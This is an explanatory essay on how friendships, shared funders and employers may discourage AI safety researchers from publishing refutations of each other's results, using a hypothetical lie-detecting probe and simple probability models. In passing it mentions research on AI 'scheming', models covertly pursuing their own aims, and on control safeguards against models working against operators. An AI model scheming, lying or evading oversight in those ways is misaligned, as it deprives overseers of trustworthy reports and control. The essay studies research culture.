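# Social costs of criticizing colleagues and shared funders in the AI safety community

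## Who does AI safety research, who pays for it and where it is criticized

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Technical AI safety research uses experiments and mathematics to study the AI systems themselves, rather than law and policy. Its researchers form a small community, and many of them are friends, have been part of the same organizations or depend on grants from the same donors. These ties may make them reluctant to publish refutations of one another's work. A refutation is a public write-up arguing that a named result, method or agenda is wrong or does not deliver what its authors claimed.

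Much of technical AI safety is called alignment research, the attempt to build AI systems that act in accordance with human values or, more modestly, do what their operators intend. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed it as "very fringe," in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. The work has since branched out. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. Others run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its operators.

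People disagree about how much of this counts as alignment. *PSA*, a June 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, named only a handful of groups that work directly on aligning superintelligent systems, among them the Alignment Research Center and parts of Google DeepMind. A commenter objected that research on supervising, testing and understanding today's models should also count, and estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". The wider definition is more useful for the question of refutations, because an evaluation or an interpretability result can also be wrong, and the people able to spot the mistake belong to the same community.

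### People, employers and money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a September 2025 post on the EA Forum, estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), the philanthropic movement from which much of AI safety's money and staff came. The author used an AI research tool to help find organizations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The method is rough. For example, the technical table lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people and with 40, though removing either row still leaves a total between 580 and 610.

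The post probably undercounts researchers more than it overcounts them. A commenter who does technical safety research at a university pointed out that it counts people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and so misses many academics and Chinese institutes. The author agreed. The omission matters here because a professor who has never held a job or a grant inside the community has less to lose by criticizing it. The post also estimates that the technical headcount grows by 21% a year, which would raise it from 600 to about 725 by September 2026 if the pace held.

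Some of these researchers work on safety teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where they study the models their employers sell. Others work at nonprofits, including METR and Apollo Research, which specialize in evaluations, and Redwood Research, which works on control. Some universities have dedicated groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and a few governments run their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, with an estimated 50 technical staff, is the largest single entry in the 2025 count. Other researchers work independently or at small firms. The best known training program, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

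Companies pay their own safety staff and governments pay for their institutes, but nonprofits and independent researchers depend heavily on philanthropy because US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research. The largest philanthropic grantmaker in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff assess projects and recommend grants. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, although other donors supplied over $200 million across all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. For technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026.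 Nonprofits use these grants to pay salaries, while individuals more often apply for smaller sums. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes one fund, started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, that gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The funding platform Manifund also lets chosen individuals, called regrantors, decide who receives a grant, and it handles the payments. Many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, according to *Regranting in 2026* (2026). An independent researcher's next grant can therefore depend on someone whose team publishes results in the same area.

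### Publication without peer review

In most sciences, a journal or conference sends a paper to reviewers before accepting it. Much AI safety research reaches readers without that step. Researchers post papers on arXiv, an online archive that does not require peer review, and companies post results on their own websites. Others publish first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

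The reason people give most often for avoiding academic venues is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world." Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described someone who expects human-level AI within two years and sees writing papers as standing around. Krueger reported in 2023 that when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided these venues, they tended to answer that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. The reviewing is also often bad. Overworked academics give papers to ChatGPT to review often enough that ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, extended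 its ethics statement to condemn the practice.

None of this is unique to AI safety. Machine learning as a whole has moved to preprints, and some safety papers later go through conference review. Reviewers do not usually rerun the experiments, so a flawed result can pass. But peer review can reduce the social cost of criticism, meaning the friendships, collaboration, jobs, access or grants that a critic loses through other people's reactions. An editor asks for objections, so nobody has to volunteer them, and the author normally does not learn who made them. A reader who finds a mistake in a preprint or a forum post has neither protection. Outside reviewers can also catch gaps in what insiders know. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field, complain that newcomers to interpretability skip the mainstream venues and then rediscover existing methods.

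AI companies review their researchers' papers before release for their own reasons. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigor. This is one person's account of one company, but it gives little reason to think that such review replaces scientific review.

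So correction falls largely to colleagues who choose to offer it, and the forums make that easy. Transformer credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with quick, detailed, good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely see. The posts on the size of the field and on the meaning of alignment are small examples. Commenters challenged the headcount, and its author conceded the point in public. *PSA* now opens with a note calling its original title "unnecessarily provocative." But these critics needed only a few minutes and some general knowledge, much less than it takes to refute an experimental result, and nobody's research program depended on the outcome.

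### From a doubt to a refutation

In a hypothetical case, the safety team at an AI company posts a result about a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The team claims the probe can tell the model's lies from its honest answers 95% of the time. A researcher at a nonprofit reads the post and notices that the lies in the test examples are longer than the honest answers. A probe that had learned only to measure length would score well on this test.

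Social costs mainly discourage researchers from voicing doubts, since nobody can punish a doubt kept private. Groupthink may also keep researchers silent, by preventing doubts from forming. A 2025 paper on research into "scheming," in which AI systems covertly pursue their own aims, warned that the field's tight-knit, overlapping set of authors runs a constant risk of "groupthink" and may read too much into signs of rogue behavior.

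To check the doubt, the researcher has to build a new test set in which lies and honest answers have the same length, and run the probe on it. If accuracy falls to about 50%, which is chance level when the set has equal numbers of each, the claim has failed. If it stays near 95%, the doubt was mistaken. A fall to 75% is awkward, because the probe still detects something, but much less than the team claimed. The check takes time that no employer or funder may have agreed to pay for. It also requires access to the model's internals, and the leading companies keep their best models closed to outsiders. The researcher may have to ask the team for data or help, which reveals the doubt. This is the first point at which social costs can stop the process, before anyone knows whether the doubt is right.

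If accuracy does collapse, someone has to write up the result carefully enough to withstand a reply from the people who know the probe best. The writer must decide whether to name the company's post or publish a general note on the dangers of unequal answer lengths, which would offend nobody but which many readers would never connect with the original claim. Worry about reactions can push the writer toward the general note, or toward sending a private message and publishing nothing. Many opinions in the field stay private. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts that the research nonprofit FAR.AI hosts, began from the observation that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and "in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces." The interviews date from 2023 and early 2024, and several of the experts named insularity among the field's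 mistakes. A critic who works at a company may also face its publication review. The former OpenAI employee said that the prospect of failing to get clearance affected which projects people took on. An employer's rule is distinct from social cost, though the two can look identical from outside.

Publishing is technically the easiest step, since a forum post goes up in minutes. The Alignment Forum is harder to join, because new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Publishing also exposes the critic most, because it attaches their name to the claim. The company's researchers may be past collaborators or friends, the company may be a future employer, and a grantmaker may think well of the original result.

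After that, people still have to read the refutation. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that machine learning readers have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference, and that the papers that get attention there become influential. If nobody shares a refutation, most readers will still believe the original claim. Colleagues who publicly endorse the refutation also bear a social cost, because they have taken a side.

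Because a refutation has to pass every one of these steps, modest discouragement adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that a doubt has a 70% chance of passing each of the five steps. About 17% of doubts then end as refutations that people read (0.7⁵). If fear of reactions lowers the chance to 60% at the four steps after noticing, the figure drops to about 9%, roughly half as many refutations. But most doubts come to nothing in both cases (83% and 91%), and most of those would have come to nothing anyway for lack of time, access or interest, so even an effect this large could be very hard to see.

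### Three kinds of criticism

People who discuss whether AI safety is open to criticism often run together three activities that carry different risks.

Refutation concerns research, as when the scheming paper challenged the methods behind a line of published findings. Criticism of an organization concerns how it is run, funded or staffed. For example, Transformer observes that METR, which tests the models of leading AI companies, has a founder and several researchers who came from those companies. It also observes that METR has hired from Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder. Criticism of a company's conduct concerns what an AI developer does as a business, such as which models it releases, what it tells the public and how it treats staff who object. The complaint about OpenAI's review of research papers is of this kind.

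A single remark can combine a judgment about a research agenda with a claim about who influences the field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations) "misguided," and has attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers." Evidence about the methods could support or undermine the judgment that the interest is misguided. The claim about who influences funding and research fashions could be true even if the methods worked perfectly.

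Freedom to make one kind of criticism does not imply freedom to make another. Someone who criticizes an AI company's conduct has an audience of journalists and regulators, and may gain standing among safety researchers who share the complaint. Someone who questions how a nonprofit spends its grants risks losing the goodwill of its staff and its funder. Refuting a research result usually means criticizing a few named people, often ones the critic will meet again, and few outside the field will notice or care. A community could thus criticize OpenAI loudly and its own institutions bluntly while its members rarely say in print that a colleague's experiment does not support the paper's claims. Evidence about criticism of companies and institutions is therefore relevant to refutation only by analogy. The narrower question is whether researchers with a friend, an employer or a funder on the other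 side are less likely to publish a doubt about a result than researchers who have the same doubt but no such tie.

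## What a critic risks, and what silence tells outsiders

A researcher who has confirmed a flaw in a colleague's result still has to decide whether to publish. The decision comes down to a short sum:

net gain to the critic = G − T − (p × L)

G is the critic's personal gain from the refutation, T is the time it takes, p is the chance that somebody resents it, and L is what the critic would lose from the resentment.

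Ozzie Gooen, who works on evaluating longtermist projects (those meant to benefit the far future), once asked whether an honest critique of one's managers is worth "the ~3% chance of resentment." He meant the figure as an illustration and was writing about employees and bosses, but it is a usable starting point for estimating a critic's risk. If a critic who is resented loses two years of work, perhaps through a lost job and a string of failed grant applications, a 3% chance of resentment means an expected loss of 0.72 months (0.03 × 24), or about three weeks.

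Now suppose the refutation saves twenty newcomers from spending a month each on a method that doesn't work. If checking and writing take the critic a month, the critic loses about 1.7 months in total, including the expected loss from resentment, and the field saves twenty. This is well worth it for the field but bad for the critic, who gets none of the saved time. Most of the newcomers will never learn that they were about to waste a month. A critic who considers only their own career stays quiet unless G is worth at least 1.7 months.

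Most critics presumably care about the field as well. A critic who valued other people's time as much as their own would publish if the chance of convincing readers exceeded about 9% (1.72 ÷ 20). One who gave other people's time a tenth of that weight would need a chance of about 86%. So a critic who doubts that readers will be convinced may stay as quiet as one who expects punishment. The economist Glenn Loury based his account of self-censorship on the same two quantities, the probability of persuasion and the size of the reputational penalty, in his Stanford lecture *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* (2026).

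The three-week loss is an average: most critics lose nothing and a few lose two years. Someone with savings and a permanent post can bear that risk more easily than someone whose grant ends in six months. The risk also grows with each refutation. A person who publishes ten, each with an independent 3% chance of causing lasting resentment, has about a 26% chance of causing it at least once.

Time and resentment are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Gooen's *Select challenges with criticism and evaluation around EA* describes how Nuño Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice reform went through several rounds of revision, mostly to balance politeness with informativeness. Sempere was criticizing an organization, but a technical critic with the same worries would also spend days on tone. Those days count as T even though the fear of resentment causes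 them. As for the benefits, a commenter on the post says that older EAs often recount how criticism won them a job or more esteem. The commenter adds that contests for the best criticism pay only the winners, so most entrants get nothing for their time.

Nobody, including the critic, knows very well how likely a critic is to be punished. Gooen noted that managers can keep their dislike to themselves and act on it later. He has also heard people in EA attribute their trouble with funders to having criticized those funders, or to not going to the right parties. An applicant who is rejected without a reason can believe either explanation. The result may be a chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they expect punishment, whether or not anyone would punish them.

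### An argument for speaking anyway

*Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, a January 2023 post on the EA Forum, argues that critics should publish even though they may lose out. Its author had moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong and kept hearing that people were holding back criticism, usually for fear of annoying an important funder. Most of that criticism concerned ideas and honesty, but the argument would also apply to refuting research results.

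The post describes eight possible outcomes, depending on whether you publish the criticism, whether it is accurate, and whether the funder pays for your work. Two of them explain the fear of publishing: you lose the grant after making either an accurate criticism or an inaccurate one. The author thinks people overestimate how likely and how bad these outcomes are, but argues that even "assuming the worst, you should pay those costs." If the criticism is accurate, other people can respond to the funder's behavior only if they see both the criticism and the lost grant, and nobody does better in the long run by faking beliefs to get money from intolerant funders. If the criticism is inaccurate, a funder might reasonably object that it reveals serious failures of reasoning, but the author suspects that honest people's worry about this is mostly imposter syndrome.

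The weak point in the accurate case is that observers cannot see what would have happened without the criticism. Suppose a funder turns down 80% of all applicants and 90% of those who have criticized it. Out of ten critics, nine would be rejected on average instead of eight, and nobody could tell which rejection was due to the criticism. The author concedes that the evidence would be probabilistic, but expects a pattern to show quickly because obviously good projects tend to win support from several funders. That may hold for outstanding projects if funders decide independently, but observers could infer much less from the rejection of an ordinary project.

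The post also treats inaccurate criticism too briefly. Even a careful researcher can publish a refutation that turns out to rest on a bug. Fear of doing so is often sensible, since it makes people rerun the experiment. A funder who counts a careless refutation against a critic is judging the critic's work, as funders should.

The larger difficulty with saying critics "should" speak is that the argument gives good reasons why the community benefits when they do, but doesn't show that speaking is safe for them, as its author acknowledges. The author's own worst case was returning to a career as a software engineer, with friends and family glad to have them back, and they acknowledge that many others have no such fallback. They suggest supporting people who suffer for good criticism, perhaps with prizes awarded later to critics whom the community had at first ignored. A prize would raise G only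 by its value multiplied by the chance of winning it. If one critic in ten won, the prize would have to be worth about seventeen months' work to offset an expected loss of 1.7 months.

One commenter had dismissed worries about lost jobs and grants as social anxiety, but then applied to an explicitly longtermist organization and was rejected at once for not being persuaded of longtermism. The commenter found the organization kind and professional, but concluded that the worries were more justified than they had seemed. The case is weak evidence about what happens to researchers who refute others' work, because an organization may reasonably want staff who share its purpose, and a researcher can refute an experiment while agreeing with the people who ran it about everything else. It does show that someone can miss out on a job for disagreeing with the people who hire, even when nobody behaves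 badly.

### Who ends up speaking

L varies from person to person, and Gooen suspects that people with a larger L also tend to have better information. He thinks the people who could give the best critiques of EA's leaders and funders generally stay quiet, while the loud critics more often have little to lose and less precise things to say. He also thinks that global health charities get franker public evaluation than longtermist groups.

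In the hypothetical case of the lie-detecting probe, a former member of the team might know that it tried three test sets and reported the one with the best score, but may also need a reference from the team. A professor with no connection to the company has nothing to fear from it, but has read only the public post. If the professor publishes and the former member doesn't, readers see the weaker objection and may conclude that it is the best one.

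Loury describes the same process as adverse selection. When candor is heavily penalized, the only people who still speak are those the penalties can't reach and those who reject the audience's values altogether, while cautious people in between withdraw. Loury's earlier essay *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* compares this to Gresham's law, in which people hoard good coins and spend bad ones until only the bad ones circulate. Moderates likewise "hoard" their opinions to avoid being mistaken for zealots.

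The comparison fits AI safety only partly. Loury writes about penalties for seeming wicked on subjects such as race, and says that most scholars learn to accept being shown wrong. Pointing out that a probe measures the length of an answer does not make a critic look wicked. But his mechanism applies if colleagues read the refutation as a sign of, for example, hostility to the company or disloyalty to a shared agenda.

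Gooen offers his claim as an impression, without a count to support it, and it has obvious exceptions. Some well-informed people have tenure or savings, so they risk less by criticizing. Some flaws are visible to anyone who downloads the data, so insiders have no advantage in finding them. His claim is most plausible when an objection depends on unpublished details, such as abandoned experiments or how a team chose its examples.

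### What an outsider can infer

A newcomer, a journalist or a grantmaker often sees only that nobody has refuted a result. Philosophers have argued about how much such silence means. Sanford Goldberg proposed that when a listener doesn't respond to a claim in conversation, others may assume by default that the listener accepts it. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) replies that some of this view's most serious shortcomings come from its distance from the actual world. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence reconsidered*, discusses the more modest version in Goldberg's 2020 book, which holds that others may assume only that the silent listener has not rejected the claim, and that even this assumption fails under conditions such as oppression or preoccupation. Those conditions would seem to cover both a frightened researcher and a busy one. A preprint also differs from a conversation in that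 nobody can see which experts have read it.

The meaning of silence depends on how likely people were to speak. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (Peot, 2013) models this reasoning for diagnosis, starting from the fact that people are more likely to report some symptoms than others. A patient who doesn't mention crushing chest pain probably has none, but a patient who doesn't mention a mild itch may well have one.

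The same reasoning applies to research results. The numbers that follow are invented. Of 100 results, 40 are flawed. Ten experts read each result, and each expert has a 50% chance of noticing a flaw if there is one. Nobody publishes a refutation of a sound result.

If 40 of 100 results are flawed, and each of ten experts has a 50% chance of noticing a given flaw and publishes 30% of the time after noticing one, then each expert has a 15% chance of refuting a flawed result. All ten stay silent with a probability of about 20% (0.85¹⁰), so about 8 of the 40 flawed results go unrefuted, along with the 60 sound ones. An outsider can therefore learn a lot from silence, because it lowers the chance that a result is flawed from 40% to about 12% (8 out of 68).

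If experts publish only 5% of the flaws they notice, each has a 2.5% chance of refuting a flawed result, and all ten stay silent about 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰). About 31 flawed results then go unrefuted, and the chance that an unrefuted result is flawed is about 34% (31 out of 91). Loury says that once enough people censor themselves, silence no longer indicates agreement and instead "signals caution." That is slightly too strong for this example, because silence still lowers the probability of a flaw by six points, but an outsider would be unwise to rely on silence.

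Fear and inattention can produce the same result in this calculation, because it depends only on the combined chance that experts notice a flaw and publish it. If experts noticed a flaw 10% of the time and published 30% of what they noticed, an unrefuted result would have about a 33% chance of being flawed, almost the same as with attentive experts who rarely speak. A low rate of refutation therefore doesn't prove that critics face social costs.

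These figures also assume that the ten experts decide independently, which is doubtful because many people in the field share an employer or a funder. Suppose instead that all ten face the same conditions, with a 30% chance that everyone who notices a flaw can safely publish and does, and a 70% chance that nobody publishes. An expert who notices a flaw still publishes 30% of the time on average, but silence from all ten now lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 32%, not 12%. An outsider who treats the silence as ten separate decisions not to object therefore overestimates how much it shows, since one shared circumstance explains all ten.

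Experts can also all miss the same flaw. If their training is so similar that either all ten notice it or none do, and each then decides independently whether to publish, the chance of a flaw is still about 26% when all ten stay silent. Groupthink would have this effect even in a community where nobody was afraid to criticize.

Silences can also become correlated because people watch one another. *The dynamics of opinion expression* (2019) models people who face a fixed penalty for speaking and do so only if they seem to be in the majority. They judge this from the people who are already speaking, so they miss anyone who silently agrees with them. A view that most people hold can therefore disappear from public discussion. The model deals with opinions and may not apply to experimental results, since a researcher with a clean experiment needs allies less than someone with an unpopular view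 does. If it does apply, a first refutation could prompt several others, and outsiders shouldn't count each of those as a separate discovery.

The closest experiment on how much social pressure changes what people say comes from college campuses. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) found that students reported different views on sensitive social and political questions in public than in private, and that the public statements were less informative. *Political opinions under pressure* (Orlando), a summary from Bocconi University, puts the loss of information at 30 to 50 percent. The students were giving attitudes on charged subjects, so the size of the effect may not carry over to technical claims. Someone could test alignment researchers the same way by asking them whether a named result holds up, promising half of them anonymity, and comparing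 the answers.

Readers may wrongly take a lack of public criticism as approval. In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, a writer who goes by Brangus complains that many EAs and rationalists (members of the community around LessWrong) do this. Friends with more standing in the field told Brangus that whenever they don't criticize someone working in AI safety, people assume they greatly admire that person. Brangus has heard others reason this way and found them hard to correct. Many people in AI safety have also told Brangus that they deliberately criticize the leading AI companies less to stay on good terms with them. The companies' control over access to their models strengthens this motive.

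This testimony is secondhand and mostly about companies' conduct, but the mistake it describes would matter just as much for research results. A reader who overestimates how often experts publish the flaws they notice will trust unrefuted results too much.

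## Friends, partners and housemates

A critic with a secure job and no need for grants can still have something to lose if the person they would refute is a close friend, partner or housemate. Closeness could prevent a refutation in four ways. The critic may fear hurting the friend or losing a place in a social circle. The critic may also trust the friend too much to check the work, or share the belief that led to the mistake. Only the two fears make people reluctant to criticize, since those who trust the work or share its assumptions don't see a problem with it.

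In the hypothetical case of the lie-detecting probe, suppose the researcher who noticed that the lies were longer lives with the probe's lead author. The author has spent a year on the probe and is relying on it in job applications. A refutation would hurt the author's prospects, and the critic would mind that even if the author took it well. This is barely a social cost, since nobody has to react badly for the critic to feel it. Anonymity wouldn't remove it either, because the refutation would do the author the same damage whoever wrote it.

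A critic may fear being excluded by people other than the author they criticize. The author's friends may take the author's side, and they may include most of the critic's friends, especially if the critic moved to a new city for the work. Housemates can't easily avoid each other for two weeks while an argument cools, and a couple who fall out over a refutation may have to find somewhere else to live. As with any chilling effect, a critic may stay silent even if these fears are mistaken.

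Friends may check each other's work less because they trust each other. A housemate who has watched an author rerun experiments late at night reasonably concludes that the author is careful. Nobody can check everything, so it makes sense to check strangers' work first. This becomes a problem when nearly everyone able to check a result is a friend of the author. Suppose a qualified stranger has a 20% chance of checking a result closely and a friend has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one close check is then 49% with three strangers, but only 40% with ten friends.

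Shared beliefs can hide the flaw even from someone who does check. If the housemates learned from the same people that models represent truth in some simple internal form, a score of 95% looks like confirmation, and neither thinks to measure the length of the answers. Someone who had spent years classifying text might think of length immediately. A promise that nobody would mind a refutation could free a frightened critic to publish, but it wouldn't help a reader notice the flaw.

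### The Bay Area and London

AI safety is so concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area that professional and private lives overlap, Transformer reports. Some researchers in EA and rationalist circles live with, date and spend their time online with only one another. The reporter thinks it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without "a handful of close friends, coworkers, and lovers" in their own office or at a leading AI company. Funders and researchers also live and work in the same few buildings.

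Even a few friendships can matter in a field of about 600 technical staff, because people tend to befriend those who work on the same subject. In an invented example, a researcher has eight close friends in the field, six of them among the 60 people in the researcher's own specialty. If a result came from five people picked at random from the whole field, the chance that at least one was a friend would be about 7%. If the five were picked from the specialty instead, the chance would be about 43%. The people best able to judge a result will therefore usually be the ones most likely to know its authors.

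Transformer's account is based on interviews and the reporter's impressions, and includes no count of friendships or example of a withheld refutation. Its sources said that people generally handle the resulting tensions in good faith, though the reporter concluded that the ties at least create the appearance of conflicts of interest. Those tensions were between companies that build AI and people trying to make sure they do so safely, which is quite different from a disagreement about an experiment. People acting in good faith can also leave a friend's errors unchallenged. A researcher may in good faith believe a friend's result without checking it or, in a way, keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings.

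The article's one small piece of evidence about trust comes from Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, Dovetail. He said that he has to investigate strangers who apply, whereas with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier." That is a sensible way to hire. Deciding whether to believe an experiment is different, but people who save time by trusting acquaintances when they hire probably sometimes do the same when they read research.

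None of this is unique to AI safety. So many academics have academic partners that the difficulty of finding two jobs at one institution is known as the "two-body problem." Personal ties alone therefore can't show that AI safety researchers refute one another less than other scientists do.

### Judging friends and judging strangers

Gooen's comparison between two parts of EA comes closer to a test. When GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, started out, its staff were not friends with the leaders of the charities they judged. Many of the people who could evaluate longtermist groups are social peers of the people who run them, and both attend EA Global conferences, as does Gooen. He thought highly of the yearly reviews that the forum user Larks used to write, but noticed that they mostly highlighted good work and contained little negative feedback. He thinks that supporting colleagues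 feels good and that the thought of them resenting you is scary.

The two cases also differ in ways other than friendship. GiveWell looks for the best charities, and a charity cooperates more readily with an evaluator who already thinks well of it. Gooen knew of little systematic work in EA on mediocre charities, partly because donors don't need it and partly, he suspected, because it would cause animosity. He also said that evaluation is expensive and that donors to longtermist work arguably have few groups to choose from. A commenter who has often criticized parts of EA added that critics of a global health program can argue about the evidence, while criticism of longtermist work is more about people, their ideas and how well they run a project.

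Refuting an experiment is more like the global health case, since there are data to argue about. Gooen observed that AI safety has many candid discussions of particular strategies and research directions, although he thought there was room for more. So his comparison supports the idea that friendship softens criticism of organizations, but gives much less reason to think that it prevents refutations.

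### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is easier to count than friendship. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used it to measure how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased algorithms. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and then had a language model discard any that weren't mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. They classed each author as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed, based on the keywords in that author's papers. Their network includes the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and links any two who had written one together.

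Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. The figure would be about 50% if pure authors paired up at random, so the divide is real. But the 83.1% probably doesn't cover the whole network, because the figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly that number if one ignores mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. They also stress how few people connect the camps, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics.

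The links among safety authors matter more for refutations. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors and 16.9% of mixed pairs. Safety authors are thus closer to each other than to ethics authors, but more than three-quarters of pairs of safety authors have no such chain, so safety does not look like a field in which everybody knows everybody.

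But the study covers a different population from the one Transformer describes. Its safety keywords include "explainability," "jailbreaking" and "human feedback." Before applying their two-paper rule, Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 pure safety authors, about sixteen times the field's estimated technical headcount. Most of them probably don't belong to the Bay Area and London circles. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, so the study misses researchers who publish only preprints or forum posts.

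Even a complete co-authorship network would not show who was friends with whom, because housemates may never write a paper together and two people on a forty-author paper may never have spoken. A link also doesn't show whether either author held back a criticism. For a better test, researchers could collect published refutations, measure the co-authorship distance between each critic and the people criticized, and compare it with the distance for other experts who were equally able to write the refutation. If critics were unusually distant, closeness would look like an obstacle to criticism, but someone would still have to interview the silent experts to learn whether they were afraid, trusting or unaware of the flaw.

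### Learning the same standards

Shared beliefs are harder to measure, and the main study of them in AI safety is descriptive. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community," meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They also argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

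They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group to find like-minded people, reads books such as *Superintelligence* with them, and discovers the forums. Later the student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on those forums. A student like this could get their friends, their career and their standards of evidence from one set of people, and the friends would have trouble noticing any gap in those standards.

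Any scientific training has some of this effect, since chemists also learn their standards from other chemists. Ahmed and colleagues described one community and chose not to explore similar ones in depth. Their account makes it plausible that AI safety researchers share blind spots, but does not establish that they share more than other scientists do.

### When a leading scientist dies

Research on the life sciences gives a better idea of how much a field's inner circle can affect what outsiders publish. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. An algorithm defined the subfields by grouping papers on similar subjects, regardless of who wrote or cited them.

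The economists matched the 3,076 affected subfields with 31,142 others in which a comparable star was still alive. To find the matches, they looked for papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations, and for stars of similar age. They then compared the change in output after a death with the change in the matched subfields over the same period, to cancel out trends common to both.

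After a star died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while papers by scientists who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. The co-authors had produced only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% by citations rose even more, by about 38%, and most of the growth came from papers that did not build on the star's work.

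Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used control over grants or journals to keep rivals away. They think the mere prospect of challenging a star deterred outsiders. According to the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), which draws on an interview with Azoulay, outsiders seem to stay away without being told to, because scientists already in the field have settled which questions to ask and how to study them. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that a star's close collaborators could still limit entry after the star's death. Fewer outsiders entered where the collaborators were especially tight-knit or held positions with influence over funding or publication.

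This is good evidence that a circle can discourage outsiders without threatening them. It is less direct evidence about whether friends refute each other, because a paper can ignore the star's work without refuting it, and a count of papers can't show whether the surviving co-authors became more critical after the star died. Their output fell, but that may be because they had lost a collaborator. A death removes a friend, a rival for grants and an authority at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of friendship.

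The economists warn against applying their results to fields with different patterns of collaboration. In AI safety, the leading companies keep their best models closed, an obstacle for outsiders that the death of a prominent researcher would not remove. Some academics also stayed away out of disdain. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened their wariness of alignment to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." Academics who felt that way may not have thought the field's results worth refuting, and were hardly afraid to challenge its leaders.

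### How closeness helps critics

Friends also have advantages as critics. Transformer credits the field's personal ties with enabling the close collaboration and information sharing that the work requires. The housemate of the probe's author can ask for the test set and find out the same day whether answer length explains the score. A stranger might wait weeks for a reply, or never get one if the data belong to a company. The housemate may also have heard about the test sets that the team abandoned.

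An objection is easier to accept from a friend, because there is less reason to suspect rivalry or hostility. A strong friendship can probably survive a refutation. Acquaintances may be harder to criticize than close friends, since a critic who sees them every week has something to lose but doesn't know them well enough to predict how they will react.

Much of this frankness is private and comes before publication, so it could reduce the number of flawed results without producing any public refutations. But the reduction would have to be large to make up for widespread reluctance to criticize publicly. In the earlier example with 40 flawed results, about 8 went unrefuted when experts published 30% of the flaws they noticed, and about 31 when they published 5%. If the reluctant experts were the authors' friends, they would have to get about 30 of the 40 flaws fixed before publication to leave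 readers no worse off than at the 30% rate. That is a lot to expect even of frank friends, and it would be harder still if they trust each other's work or share blind spots.

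## Present and future employers

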